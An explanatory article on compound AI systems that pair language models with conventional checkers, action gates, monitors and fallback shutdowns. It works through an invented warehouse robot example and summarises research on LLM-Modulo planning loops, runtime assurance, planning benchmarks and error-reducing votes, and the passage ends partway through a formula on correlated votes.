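# Systems that combine language models, conventional software and automatic shutdown monitors

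## What these systems are made of

A language model is a neural network that has learned, from large amounts of text, to continue or answer text. A vision-language model also takes images. Neither can move or delete anything by itself, so engineers connect it to other software. *The shift from models to compound AI systems* (Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues, 2024) calls the result a compound AI system, which handles a task with "multiple interacting components", such as repeated calls to models, search tools and other programs. Many compound systems exist only to give better answers. Where the system controls a machine or can change a company's files, engineers often add ordinary programs that check what the language model proposes, monitors that watch for problems, and a simple fallback that takes over or stops the machine when a problem occurs. The need for these parts is clearest in robots,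 because a robot's mistake can injure somebody before anyone has time to check the logs.

### One instruction, followed through

In a simplified, invented example, a robot arm stands beside a conveyor belt in a warehouse. The belt holds four cardboard boxes, a crate of tinned food and a bottle of bleach. A worker says, "Clear the belt."

The instruction goes first to the generator, the capable but unverified part that proposes a plan or action. Here it is a vision-language model, which receives the instruction, a photograph of the belt and a list of movements the arm can perform. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes early planners of this type, which can turn a request for a bottle of water from the kitchen into a sequence of given skills, such as moving to a place and grabbing an object.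 For the belt, the sequence might be to grip the first box, lift it, carry it to bin A and let go, then move on to the next box. Many robots have another generator below the planner, called a robot policy. This is a learned program that turns camera images, sensor readings and instructions into movements.

The plan then goes to a checker, a conventional program that tests a proposal against explicit rules or a formal model and always gives the same result for the same proposal. Suppose the rules require the plan to include every item on the belt, put no more in a bin than it holds, and never have the arm lift more than 15 kilograms. The crate weighs 18 kilograms, so the checker rejects the plan and reports the broken rule. The language model then proposes pushing the crate onto a roller table instead, and the new plan passes. LLM-Modulo, a framework for planning with language models, is built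 around this kind of loop.

A plan consists of steps like "lift the box", but the motors need numerical commands many times a second. The gate is the point just before execution where a program allows, changes or refuses each action, or orders a halt. *A Comprehensive Survey on Physical Risk Control* (Kojima, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes typical software limits, including caps on speed and torque, and virtual fences that keep a robot inside a permitted area. If the robot policy orders 1.5 metres per second while a worker stands close by, the gate might cut the speed to 0.25 metres per second. Kim and colleagues want a "decision gate" for plans, which does the checker's job, as well as an "action gate" for motor commands, because a sensible plan can still become dangerous once the arm drifts from its expected position or touches something nobody had modelled.

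The gate has to check whether the machine can still avoid breaking a rule later, as well as whether it is breaking one now. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has hit nothing yet, but no driver could prevent the crash. They therefore separate the states that break no rule from the smaller set of states from which the machine can go on breaking no rule. A machine moving straight towards an obstacle at distance *d*, with speed *v* and maximum braking *a*, is in the smaller set only if it can still stop in time, which requires *v*² ≤ 2*ad*. An arm that can brake at 2 metres per second squared and is a quarter of a metre from a post must be moving towards it at 1 metre per second or less. The gate has to refuse a command that would take it faster, even though the arm would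 not yet have touched anything.

A monitor watches the running system or its surroundings and raises an alarm. The gate checks one command at a time, but a monitor can track a problem that builds up, such as a grip that has been loosening for three seconds. The alarm triggers the fallback, a simpler controller or prepared manoeuvre, which in this warehouse brakes the arm and holds it still with the gripper closed. The aim is a safe state, in which the system can remain without causing harm. Ground vehicles can stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying, so Hobbs and colleagues give circling patterns as the equivalent for aircraft, and safe orbits for spacecraft.

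*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes the division of labour as one between capability and authority. The learned part supplies the capability, and its authority to move anything depends on the parts around it. This works only if the learned part cannot bypass them. Zaharia and colleagues point out that a designer can either write the control logic in ordinary code that calls a language model or let the model's output determine when its tools are called. In the second design, if the checker is just another tool, it runs only when the model calls it. Kim and colleagues therefore require every plan and command to pass through the safeguards before it reaches the robot's motors.

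### The leaking bottle

Suppose the bleach bottle has a cracked cap and bin A already holds an open tub of acidic limescale remover. Bleach and acid react to produce chlorine, a poisonous gas.

The language model is the only part likely to contain this fact, because warnings about it are common in the kind of text these models are trained on. A current model would very probably give the right answer if asked directly, but here it was only given an instruction about the belt. The crack may also be too small to show in the photograph, and the model may flag the danger on one run but send the bottle to bin A with the boxes on the next.

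The checker passes that plan every time. The bottle weighs a kilogram and the bin has room, so the plan breaks no rule, and the program is working as written. Zheng and colleagues call this difficulty the specification bottleneck. Safety requirements are scattered across regulations, operating procedures, incident reports and unspoken expectations, and somebody has to turn them into conditions that a program can test. Adding the missing rule would not be enough. A rule against putting bleach with acids does nothing if the software that interprets the camera image has recorded the object as "bottle, sealed, contents unknown". Similarly, Zheng and colleagues describe a vehicle whose internal description of the scene omits a pedestrian, so that the reasoning that follows can be formally correct but based on a false description.

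Every speed and force is within its limits at the gate. Kim and colleagues similarly argue that a filter for physical safety cannot detect when the context makes it dangerous to hand someone a knife.

The remaining component, the monitor, has a fair chance of detecting something, because a wet belt looks unusual and wet plastic slips in the gripper. But it can only report an anomaly, a situation or behaviour unlike those in which engineers know that the system works. An anomaly need not be dangerous. A burst bag of rice might set off the same alarm as chlorine, and the alarm wouldn't show which was the cause.

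If the alarm does come, the fallback stops the arm. This is safe over bare floor but not over bin A, where the bottle would keep dripping into the limescale remover. Kim and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a household robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A fixed rule against hot objects near children would reject the robot's plan and leave it standing still with the pan in its grip. They propose instead to turn the hazard into a limit that the action gate can enforce, a moving keep-out zone around the child with a radius of, say, 1 metre for heat instead of 0.3 metres for an ordinary collision. The robot would then slow down, go round the child and put the pan down farther away. They argue for this design but report no trial of it. The warehouse system has no comparable way to turn the model's knowledge of bleach into a limit on where the arm may go.

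A badly placed stop also matters more at some sites than at others. Kojima and colleagues argue that pressing the emergency stop button solves the problem in a factory or laboratory that keeps people away from the machine. In a home or café, people and the robot have to carry on afterwards, and somebody must still deal with whatever the robot was doing when it stopped.

### Why each kind of part should cover for the other

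| | Language models | Conventional programs |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Broad, including hazards that nobody thought to list | Nothing beyond what someone specified |
| Input | Plain speech, photographs, vague requests | Fixed formats and named quantities |
| Output | Can vary from one run to the next | The same for the same input |
| Guarantees | None for any single answer | Exact, and sometimes provable, for the stated rules |
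| Time | A delay, often longer for larger models | Usually fast enough to screen motor commands |

Nearly every weakness in one column is matched by a strength in the other. Training can influence a neural network, but Zaharia and colleagues think it nearly impossible to guarantee that the network will avoid a given behaviour; a program that filters the output gives tighter control. A program cannot interpret "clear the belt", but a language model can turn the phrase into steps that the program can test. A language model may also be too slow to prevent a collision, so limits on movement that must act quickly belong in the gate, and the model is used earlier, to shape the plan.

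In a hypothetical example from Zaharia and colleagues, the best model solves 30% of programming-contest problems, and tripling its training budget would raise this to 35%. Drawing many answers from the existing model and testing each one might raise it to 80%. The gain depends on having a good test. A computer can test a contest program by running it and comparing the results, and it can test a weight limit just as easily, but an instruction like "Do nothing dangerous with the bottle" is harder to test.

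The table therefore supports only an expectation. Neither column is enough in the case of bleach, because the model has broad knowledge but isn't guaranteed to use it, and the guarantee in the other column doesn't extend to bleach without a rule about it.

### Four words for how well the parts work

Engineers call a checker sound if it never accepts a proposal that breaks its rules. Under the 15-kilogram limit, a sound checker rejects every plan to lift the crate listed at 18 kilograms, however many plans the language model produces. Soundness is relative to the rules and facts supplied. A sound checker can approve the bleach plan if no rule forbids it, or a plan to lift the 18-kilogram crate if the database lists it at 12 kilograms.

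Soundness alone is also easy to achieve, since a checker that rejects every plan is sound. A system is complete if it finds a solution whenever one exists. Pushing the crate would work, but if the language model only ever proposes lifting it, the checker rejects every plan and the belt stays full. The system is then sound but incomplete. Even a perfect checker can't fix this, because it only checks the plans it receives.

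People can rarely make such clean statements about monitors, so they describe them with rates. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that trigger an alarm, and the miss rate is the share of dangerous cases that do not. Suppose the arm makes 1,000 harmless movements and 10 dangerous ones in a month. The monitor raises an alarm on 20 of the harmless ones, a false alarm rate of 2%, and misses one of the dangerous ones, a miss rate of 10%. Although both rates look respectable, 20 of the 29 alarms are false, and the staff may well start to ignore them. At the same two rates, an even larger share of alarms would be false if dangerous movements were rarer.

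Making a given monitor more sensitive usually lowers the miss rate and raises the false alarm rate, and the right balance depends on how much harm each error does. Hobbs and colleagues compare lift doors with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16 fighter. Reopening a lift door needlessly does little harm, while failing to detect a passenger does a great deal. The F-16 system takes over and pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. One pilot in a study of that system thought that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch it off and lose all of its protection. Its developers accordingly ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second and preventing collisions third.

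### Three events that share the name "shutdown"

Shutdown sometimes means refusing a single action. For example, the monitor blocks a movement that is too fast, the robot policy issues a slower one, and the job continues. Zheng and colleagues call this shielding, and also use the term when the monitor modifies the action instead of rejecting it.

Shutdown can also mean switching control from the generator to a simpler fallback, under which the machine may keep moving. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two ways of giving control back. An unlatched system returns it as soon as the warning condition clears, which can make the machine switch back and forth between controllers near the boundary. A latched system keeps the fallback in charge until a separate condition is met, for instance that a set time has passed or that a person has looked into the problem.

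A halt is stricter because it stops the system's activity and keeps it stopped until something outside the system permits a restart. The warehouse arm can halt, but an aircraft in flight cannot, even when its software malfunctions badly.

The same distinctions apply to a software agent, a language model that operates programs and files for a user. Refusing one action might mean blocking a command to delete a folder. A fallback might leave the agent running with permission to read files but not change them. A halt would end the process and withdraw the agent's passwords until an administrator restores them. A claim that a system "shuts down when something goes wrong" could refer to any of these responses, which protect against different failures.

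### Where the design comes from

The oldest forerunner of the automatic shutdown monitor is the safety interlock, which keeps two conditions from occurring together, as when a lift cannot move while its doors are open. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) shows how dangerous it can be to remove such devices. The Therac-20, a radiotherapy machine, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks. Its successor, the Therac-25, relied more on software for protection, and between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six known massive overdoses, some of them fatal. Investigators later found related faults in the Therac-20's software, but its hardware had kept them from injuring anyone. Leveson and Turner report that the manufacturer's remedies included a circuit that detected unsafe radiation and cut the beam after a single pulse, whatever the software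 was doing. Control engineers generalised the idea into runtime assurance, in which a monitor and a backup controller filter the commands of an unverified main controller; the Simplex architecture is a well-known form. In May 2016 a system of this kind on an F-16 rescued a student pilot who had passed out in a turn and was diving from over 17,000 feet. It rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The main controller in that case was the pilot, but the method would have been the same for a neural network, which explains much of its appeal to people who build robots around learned programs.

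These systems also descend from neuro-symbolic programs, which combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning, the application of explicit rules to explicit facts. In Google's AlphaGeometry, a language model suggests new points and lines for a geometry problem and a symbolic engine works out what follows from them. Zaharia and colleagues place its results between those of silver and gold medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2024 they used the term "compound AI systems" for a much wider family, which also includes chatbots that search the web and programs that sample many answers and choose one by vote. *Towards Resource-Efficient Compound AI Systems*, by Choudhry, Choukse and colleagues, uses the term in the same broad sense but deals with wasted computing power, so the label alone implies nothing about safety. Zaharia and colleagues warn that combining parts, even a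 chatbot and a content filter, can create security risks that the individual models do not have.

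## Language models that propose and programs that check

In the warehouse example, the language model revised its plan after the checker rejected the first one. *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposed this loop as a general framework called LLM-Modulo.

### The loop, step by step

The loop starts with a written problem. If details are missing, the language model can help the user add them. The model then writes a first candidate plan.

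The candidate plan goes to a set of checkers, which Kambhampati and colleagues call critics. Each critic may need the plan in its own format. For example, one that looks for clashes in time needs a timetable, and one that looks for missing steps needs a list of actions and their conditions. A "reformulator", often a language model itself, translates the plan into these formats. This is a weak spot because the critic checks only the translation. If the original plan says to empty a bin and then fill it, and the translation swaps the two steps, the critic checks a different plan from the original. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest extra critics for the translation's syntax, but a translation with correct syntax can still be wrong. It is safer to execute the translated plan that passed the checks than the original text.

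Hard critics test whether a plan is correct, including whether each action is possible when its turn comes and whether there are enough resources. Soft critics judge qualities such as style and fit with the user's preferences. Kambhampati and colleagues let language models act as soft critics but not as hard ones. The system can output a plan only after every hard critic has accepted it.

One hard critic is VAL, a program that checks plans written in PDDL, the standard language for planning problems. A PDDL description lists the initial facts, the goal, and the available actions. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it can happen, and effects, which change the facts. In Blocks World, a classic test problem about stacking coloured blocks, a hand can pick up a block only if the hand is empty and nothing is on top of the block. Suppose the red block is on the blue one, and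 the goal is to have blue on red. The plan "pick up blue, put it on red" fails at the first step, and VAL reports the unmet precondition. A valid plan takes red off blue, puts red on the table, picks up blue and puts it on red. VAL goes through these four steps, updates the facts after each one, and accepts the plan because the goal is true at the end.

A critic that rejects a plan can report only the rejection, name one error, list every error or suggest a repair. A controller combines this feedback into a single prompt, and the language model tries again until a plan passes or the permitted rounds run out. People do not take part in this loop. An expert helps write the rules once for each type of problem, and the user clarifies each new problem once. Kambhampati and colleagues limit human involvement partly to save people's time and partly because a person who keeps giving hints may end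 up doing the planning.

The hard critics make the loop sound, whatever plans the language model proposes. Whether the loop is also complete depends on the model.

A planner, a conventional program that searches for a plan, can sometimes repair a language model's faulty plan. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) passed plans from OpenAI's GPT-4 to a planner called LPG, which repairs a plan step by step. In Blocks World, LPG needed an average of 8.9 search steps when it started from GPT-4's plan, 15.8 when it started from nothing and 20.1 when it started from a random plan. A language model's plan can therefore be a useful draft even when it is faulty. But LPG needs the whole problem written in PDDL. Kambhampati and colleagues concede that where a planner can solve a problem outright, it can be orders of magnitude cheaper to run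 than a language model. They argue for the loop because people cannot easily express some problems in a planner's language.

### Results with GPT-4

The best-known results for the loop come from Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, who tested GPT-4 in 2023 with up to 15 rounds of feedback from VAL. The results are out of date as a measure of what language models can do, but they still show how the loop behaves.

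| Problem set | GPT-4 alone, first try | GPT-4 with VAL, on 50 problems it had failed | Average rounds when solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks World | 34.3% of 600 | 82% | 3.7 |
| Logistics (parcels, trucks and aircraft) | 14% of 200 | 70% | 3.3 |
| Disguised Blocks World | 4.3% of 600 | 10% | 7.0 |

The disguised version has the same rules under misleading names, so "pick up" becomes "attack" and "hand empty" becomes "harmony". The names make no difference to a planner, but GPT-4 did far worse with them, which suggests that it had relied on familiar words rather than on the stated rules. VAL's feedback was still accurate, but it helped little because the model could not come up with plausible plans.

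Kambhampati and colleagues also report a trial on travel planning, where requests come in ordinary language and include budgets and preferences. The best existing methods with GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, had succeeded on 0.7% of requests. With automated critics and at most 10 rounds, the success rate was about six times the baseline, which is only around 4% if the baseline is that 0.7%. The results on the work of building critics were more encouraging. Language models wrote working code for the hard critics and several of the common-sense ones and, with light human supervision, listed the kinds of critic needed.

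Some of the gain might come from having more tries rather than from the checker. To separate the two effects, *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) tested GPT-4 on 100 Blocks World problems under three conditions. GPT-4 solved 40 in a single try, 55 when a second copy of GPT-4 criticised its plans, and 88 when the plan validator VAL did. The second copy approved 92 final plans, of which 38, or about two in five, were invalid.

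*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) reports the opposite error in a wider set of problems, including arithmetic puzzles and colouring the points of a graph. GPT-4 often rejected its own correct answers, and self-criticism made the results worse in nearly every domain. A sound checker improved them in every domain. Most of the improvement remained when Stechly and colleagues removed the feedback and just repeated the original question until the checker accepted an answer, which only works if the model's answers vary. Similarly, in the Blocks World experiment, a bare "valid" or "invalid" from VAL led to 37 solutions in 50 problems, against 43 with detailed errors, and with so few problems that difference could easily be chance. The checker seems to help mainly by rejecting bad answers, and less by explaining what is wrong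 with them.

### How many attempts are enough

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With *p* = 0.34 and *k* = 15, all 15 attempts fail with probability 0.66¹⁵, or about 0.002, so the loop should succeed 99.8% of the time. The measured success rate for Blocks World was 82%.

The comparison is unfair, though, because GPT-4's 34% comes from all 600 problems and its 82% from 50 that it had already failed, which were presumably harder. Adding the first-try successes back in gives a rough overall rate of 34% + (0.82 × 66%), or 88%. The later experiment allows a fair comparison because it used the same 100 problems with and without VAL. There *p* was 0.40, and the loop solved 88% of the problems, compared with the 99.95% that the formula predicts.

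One likely reason is that *p* differs from problem to problem. Suppose that 88 of the 100 problems each have a 45% chance per attempt and the other 12 have no chance at all. The average is still 40%, but 15 independent attempts would solve the 88 and none of the others. Other mixtures would fit the result too, but with any mixture, using the average *p* in the formula gives a figure at least as high as the true one, and usually higher.

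The attempts also affect one another. Valmeekam and his co-authors ran GPT-4 at temperature 0, a setting at which a model always picks its most probable output, so a new plan appeared only because the feedback had changed the prompt. A model that has misunderstood a problem may repeat the mistake in a different form. An engineer cannot use the first-try success rate to calculate how often the loop will end without a plan, and has to measure this by running the loop on realistic problems with the real limit on rounds.

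Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025), in *The 4/δ Bound*, offer a formula for the expected number of attempts when a language model writes software and a formal verifier, a program that tries to prove software correct, checks it. They divide the work into four stages: writing the code, compiling it, finding the loop invariants and completing the proof. (A loop invariant is a statement that remains true every time a loop in the program repeats, and the proof depends on it.) Each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability δ. After a failure the system repeats the same stage, which therefore takes 1/δ attempts on average. Four stages take

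1/δ + 1/δ + 1/δ + 1/δ = 4/δ.

The average is 8 attempts for δ = 0.5 and about 13 for δ = 0.3. Individual runs can exceed this average, and at δ = 0.5 nearly 2% would need more than 15 attempts even if every assumption held.

The assumptions are strong. δ must be greater than zero, the same at all four stages and constant over time. Earlier failures must not affect the next attempt. A failure must also never send the system back to an earlier stage, but in practice a failed proof often means that the code is wrong. The stages can also differ greatly in difficulty. If three of them succeed 80% of the time and one succeeds 10% of the time, the expected total is 13.75 attempts, but using the average success rate of 62.5% in the formula would give 6.4. Using the lowest rate for δ gives an upper bound of 40, which is too loose to help much with planning.

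Dantas and colleagues report that more than 90,000 trials agree closely with the formula. These trials were simulations that drew random numbers from the same mathematical model, and no language model took part. They confirm the algebra but provide no evidence that real systems meet the assumptions. The 12 unsolved Blocks World problems suggest that planning loops do not meet them. For a problem that the model cannot solve, δ is zero and the expected number of attempts is infinite.

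*Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (Pirzada, Parsert and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that finds loop invariants for C programs. The tool first runs a verifier called ESBMC on the program as it stands, then tries simple invariants listed by ordinary code, and calls a language model only if both steps fail. ESBMC checks every suggested invariant from either source. With the best model, the tool solved 431 of 499 problems, and ordinary code found the invariants for 75 problems without any call to a language model. When the budget runs out, the tool reports "unknown". The paper describes the method as "always sound but incomplete". It has to be incomplete because no algorithm can find a suitable invariant for every program.

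### Newer models that plan well

Kambhampati and colleagues built LLM-Modulo on the premise that language models cannot plan by themselves. That was a fair reading of the evidence in 2024, but it no longer holds for the strongest models. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave language models 360 new tasks in eight domains from an international planning competition. These tasks were much harder than the ones GPT-4 had failed. The older Blocks World problems had at most five blocks, while some of the new ones had hundreds and needed plans of more than 1,000 steps.

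Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 tasks. The best conventional planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234 within 30 minutes per task. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 205, and GPT-3.5 solved none. When random strings replaced all the names, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231, but GPT-5 fell to 152. Gemini's written reasoning showed that it often recognised four of the eight domains despite the changed names, so memory may have helped there. But in the four domains it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer tasks than before, so memory of familiar puzzles can't be the main explanation.

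The lead over the planner is small and varies by domain. In Childsnack, a domain about making and serving sandwiches, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of 45 tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 23. In Rovers, which is about planning the work of exploration vehicles, Gemini solved 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. The planner ran on one processor core and often finished within seconds, while the language models needed large clusters of specialised chips. Corrêa and colleagues also accepted any valid plan, however long. Conventional planners still have a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest plan.

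Corrêa and colleagues used VAL, a conventional checker, to test every plan from the language models, and discarded those that failed. The 245 plans counted for Gemini 3.1 Pro are therefore the ones that passed. Without VAL, a user would still have had those 245 plans, but no guarantee of which of the model's answers were valid.

In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), language models turn the request into a PDDL description and correct it over several rounds, then a conventional planner finds the plan. The paper compares this arrangement with the same models planning alone on four sets of problems from PlanBench, a standard benchmark.

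| Model | Alone | With a planner |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, Logistics | 49% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4, disguised Blocks World | 33% | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini, average of four sets | 77% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, average of four sets | 75% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, average of four sets | about 98% | about 98% |

Pairing a model with a planner helped the models that had room to improve but made no real difference to Gemini 3 Flash. On hard instances of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes through corridors, it lowered Gemini 3 Flash's score from 76% to 68% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 78% to 20%. A strong model may find a plan more reliably than it can describe the puzzle in PDDL, the planner's input language, and the planner can only solve the puzzle as the model describes it.

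These percentages are less reliable than the counts from Corrêa and colleagues, because another language model, GPT-5-mini, decided whether each plan matched the reference answer. When La Malfa and colleagues had it judge the same results three times, the success rate for one set of problems varied by as much as 12 points. That variation could account for the fall from 76% to 68%, but not the rise from 33% to 100%. GPT-5.4's low scores when working alone are also odd, given that the older GPT-5 solved 152 of the harder disguised tasks in the other study. Some of the gain may therefore reflect how the researchers ran the model in those solo tests.

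With a strong generator, then, a checker adds little to the share of problems solved, but it still matters for the remaining errors. A site that carries out 1,000 plans a day from a model that is right 98% of the time would carry out about 20 faulty ones, with nothing to distinguish them from the other 980. A sound checker would stop every faulty plan that breaks one of its rules. Having several models vote might also catch some, but without a guarantee. Checking is often quick. Tihanyi, Bisztray and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability Detection*, showed three chat models a short program and asked for its security flaws. All three reported that a sum would grow too large for the computer to store, but the checker ESBMC proved in 0.73 seconds that it would not.

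Tihanyi and colleagues include a case where the advantage is reversed. A second program repeats a loop a billion times. A language model can easily identify the loop as harmless, but ESBMC would have taken about 12.7 hours to go through every repetition. A checker that slow is no use to a robot waiting for its next instruction, so designers have to leave things out of the rules and the description of the world to keep them simple enough to check in time.

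### Valid plans for the wrong world

Kambhampati and colleagues write that a plan accepted by VAL is "guaranteed correct by its model". They use "model" to mean the formal description of the world that VAL works from, so the plan is guaranteed correct only according to that description.

In an invented example, the warehouse arm cannot lift the 18-kilogram crate, so the language model proposes pushing it onto a roller table. The checker's description of this action has two preconditions, that the crate is on the belt and that the table is clear, and one effect, that the crate moves from the belt to the table. Both preconditions hold and the belt is empty at the end, so the plan is valid. But no one has set the brake on the rollers, so the crate rolls off the far end of the table onto a walkway. The checker applies its rules correctly but misses this hazard because its description of the world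 includes neither the brake nor the walkway.

Adding "the brake is set" as a third precondition would take one line. The checker would then reject the plan and name the unmet condition, and the language model would probably propose setting the brake first. But somebody has to know that the line is missing, and nothing in the loop shows this. People soon notice a rule that is too strict, because the checker keeps rejecting plans they can see are fine. A missing precondition is harder to notice because the checker accepts more plans, which makes the system appear to be doing better.

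An experiment in the 2023 planning study shows how large this effect can be. Valmeekam and colleagues rechecked GPT-4's Blocks World plans after deliberately removing all the preconditions from the world description, along with every effect that makes a fact stop being true, such as the hand no longer being empty once it holds a block. About 35% of the plans were correct under the full description and about 61% under the reduced one, so roughly a quarter of the plans became valid only because the description was less complete. An accidental gap would usually be much smaller, but it would bias the check in the same direction.

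Language models increasingly write these descriptions, which saves experts a great deal of work. Kambhampati and colleagues recommend this, provided that people review the result, and the available measurements suggest that review is necessary. Tihanyi and colleagues describe PropertyGPT, a system in which GPT-4 writes rules for checking smart contracts, which are programs that handle money on a blockchain. It recovered 80% of the rules in a reference set. Its rules exposed real flaws, but a contract that broke only a missing rule would have passed.

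Sometimes the rule is present but means something different from what the user intended. La Malfa and colleagues found this in a benchmark of trip-planning problems, where the reference answers count a travel day as a day in both cities, but GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 counted it only for the city of departure. A planner can produce an itinerary that is provably correct under one reading but leaves a traveller who meant the other a day short.

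In the system of La Malfa and colleagues, a language model compares the PDDL description with the original request, so this step is not sound, unlike the planner that follows it. If the same language model writes the description and proposes the plans, it may also overlook the brake both times. That would be a common-cause failure, in which the generator and the checker fail for the same reason. As with the bleach, limits on the arm's speed and force might not help.

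A human reviewer is more independent but can still make mistakes. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave 48 people GPT-4's suggestions for a Blocks World problem, three accepted a wrong one. The participants had a complete plan and only had to check its steps. Someone reviewing the description of the roller table would have to notice that it leaves out a brake, and would probably need to have seen the table to do so.

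## Several language models in one system

Adding more models can help catch an oversight like the missing brake on the roller table. A designer can give each model a different part of the work, put the same question to several models and take a vote, or have one model review what another proposes. How much this helps depends largely on how often the models are wrong about the same cases.

### Dividing the work

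GURU, a system for engineering and operations from the Los Angeles company MSBAI, divides authority as well as labour among its components. *GURU* (2026), by Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, explains that learned models suggest actions, a rules engine can reject them, and a validated physics program has final authority.

Suppose an engineer wants to simulate the airflow around a new aircraft. A language model translates the request into a "Common Internal Language", which records each quantity with its type and unit so that later programs don't confuse 3 feet with 3 metres. Planning agents then work out the steps, Action agents choose settings, and Navigation agents operate the simulation software. Many of these agents are programs trained for one job rather than language models. A rules engine checks every consequential action against hard limits before it reaches a tool, and a good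 score elsewhere cannot make up for a broken limit. Finally, the physics program confirms or rejects the result.

In 100 simulations of aircraft shapes new to the system, with one attempt each, the share that settled on a stable answer rose from under 1% to 74%. The rules layer accounted for 13 percentage points, in a comparison with and without it, on a measure of how well the simulation captures the thin layer of air next to the aircraft's skin. These results measure useful work, not how often a dangerous action would get past the rules engine. Other applications are less advanced. GURU has coordinated teams of 200 aircraft only in simulation, and Grosvenor and colleagues describe several of the mechanisms for reactor control as research targets.

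Dividing the work does not provide a backup. If four parts work in sequence and each is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chain is right only about 96% of the time. GURU's protection comes from the parts that can block an action, and they can block only the errors they can detect. If the language model mistranslates the engineer's request, the physics program may correctly confirm that a simulation is valid even though it models the wrong aircraft.

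### Voting on a million small steps

Voting provides a backup, because one wrong answer need not decide the outcome. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used voting to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves, so a model that makes one mistake in every thousand moves has practically no chance of finishing on its own.

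The system makes a fresh call to the language model for every move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy that solves the puzzle, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model outputs the next move and the resulting position. The system repeats the call until one answer has *k* more votes than any other, then uses that answer as the starting point for the next move.

The effect of *k* is easy to work out if the right answer, with probability *p*, competes against a single wrong one. For every sequence of votes that ends with the right answer *k* ahead, there is a mirror-image sequence that ends with the wrong answer *k* ahead. The first sequence contains *k* more right votes and *k* fewer wrong ones, so it is (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k* times as likely. The chance that the right answer wins is therefore

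1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*).

If the model is wrong once in 1,000 answers, the formula gives these results:

| Lead required (*k*) | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of finishing without error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 in 1,000 | Practically none |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

Meyerson and colleagues required a winning answer to lead by three votes, and the system completed the puzzle without a mistake. Every vote came from one small model, OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, so the result shows what repeated answers from one model can do but isn't evidence about combining different models.

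The formula assumes that the votes are independent. To check this, Meyerson and colleagues had the model answer 10,000 randomly chosen steps twice, and found no step that it got wrong both times. This is limited evidence of independence, because at an error rate of one in 1,000, each run would contain only about ten errors. Even if one in ten of those errors recurred, the expected overlap would be one step.

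The full run was a better test, and some errors did recur in it. If every step were equally difficult, the first two votes should both have been wrong on one or two steps at most. The number was much higher when the system accepted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding both kinds of answer reduced the number, since excessive length and bad formatting are signs that the model's reasoning has gone wrong.

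One step still needed 18 votes. In two of the sample answers, the model read the wrong end of a list as the top of a peg and proposed illegally putting disk 13 on disk 2. These two answers described the resulting position differently, so the system counted them as separate candidates, which may have helped the right answer to win.

The puzzle suits voting unusually well. Each step has one right answer that fits on a line, so a program can count identical answers. The steps are much alike, and the model gets nearly all of them right. The researchers also already knew the right answers, so they could measure the error rate on a sample and choose *k* before paying for a million steps. But a few lines of code could have checked every move or solved the puzzle, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge. Voting would be more useful for tasks that no such program can handle, but their error rates are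 also harder to measure. The researchers report promising early experiments on multiplying five- and six-digit numbers. Extending the method to tasks where the model must find the strategy itself is still only a proposal.

### What shared errors do to a vote

A simple majority of three shows how much depends on independence. Suppose three models answer a yes-or-no question, each is wrong with probability *p*, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong if exactly two models are wrong, which can happen in three ways, or if all three are:

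3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³.

For *p* = 0.1%, this is about 0.0003%, or three in a million. Voting has made errors more than 300 times rarer.

If the three models share a fifth of their errors, the vote is wrong on all of the 0.02% of questions where those errors occur. Each model's other errors, on 0.08% of questions, remain independent and add only about 0.0002% to the vote's error rate. The total is just over 0.02%, nearly 70 times the rate when all errors are independent. The vote still makes only about a fifth as many errors as a single model, but adding more models that share the same errors cannot bring the rate below 0.02%.

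Correlation is a common way to describe such overlap. It is 0 when two models' errors are unrelated and 1 when the models always fail together. A formula in *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) converts *N* votes whose errors have an average correlation ρ into an equivalent number of independent votes:

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ).

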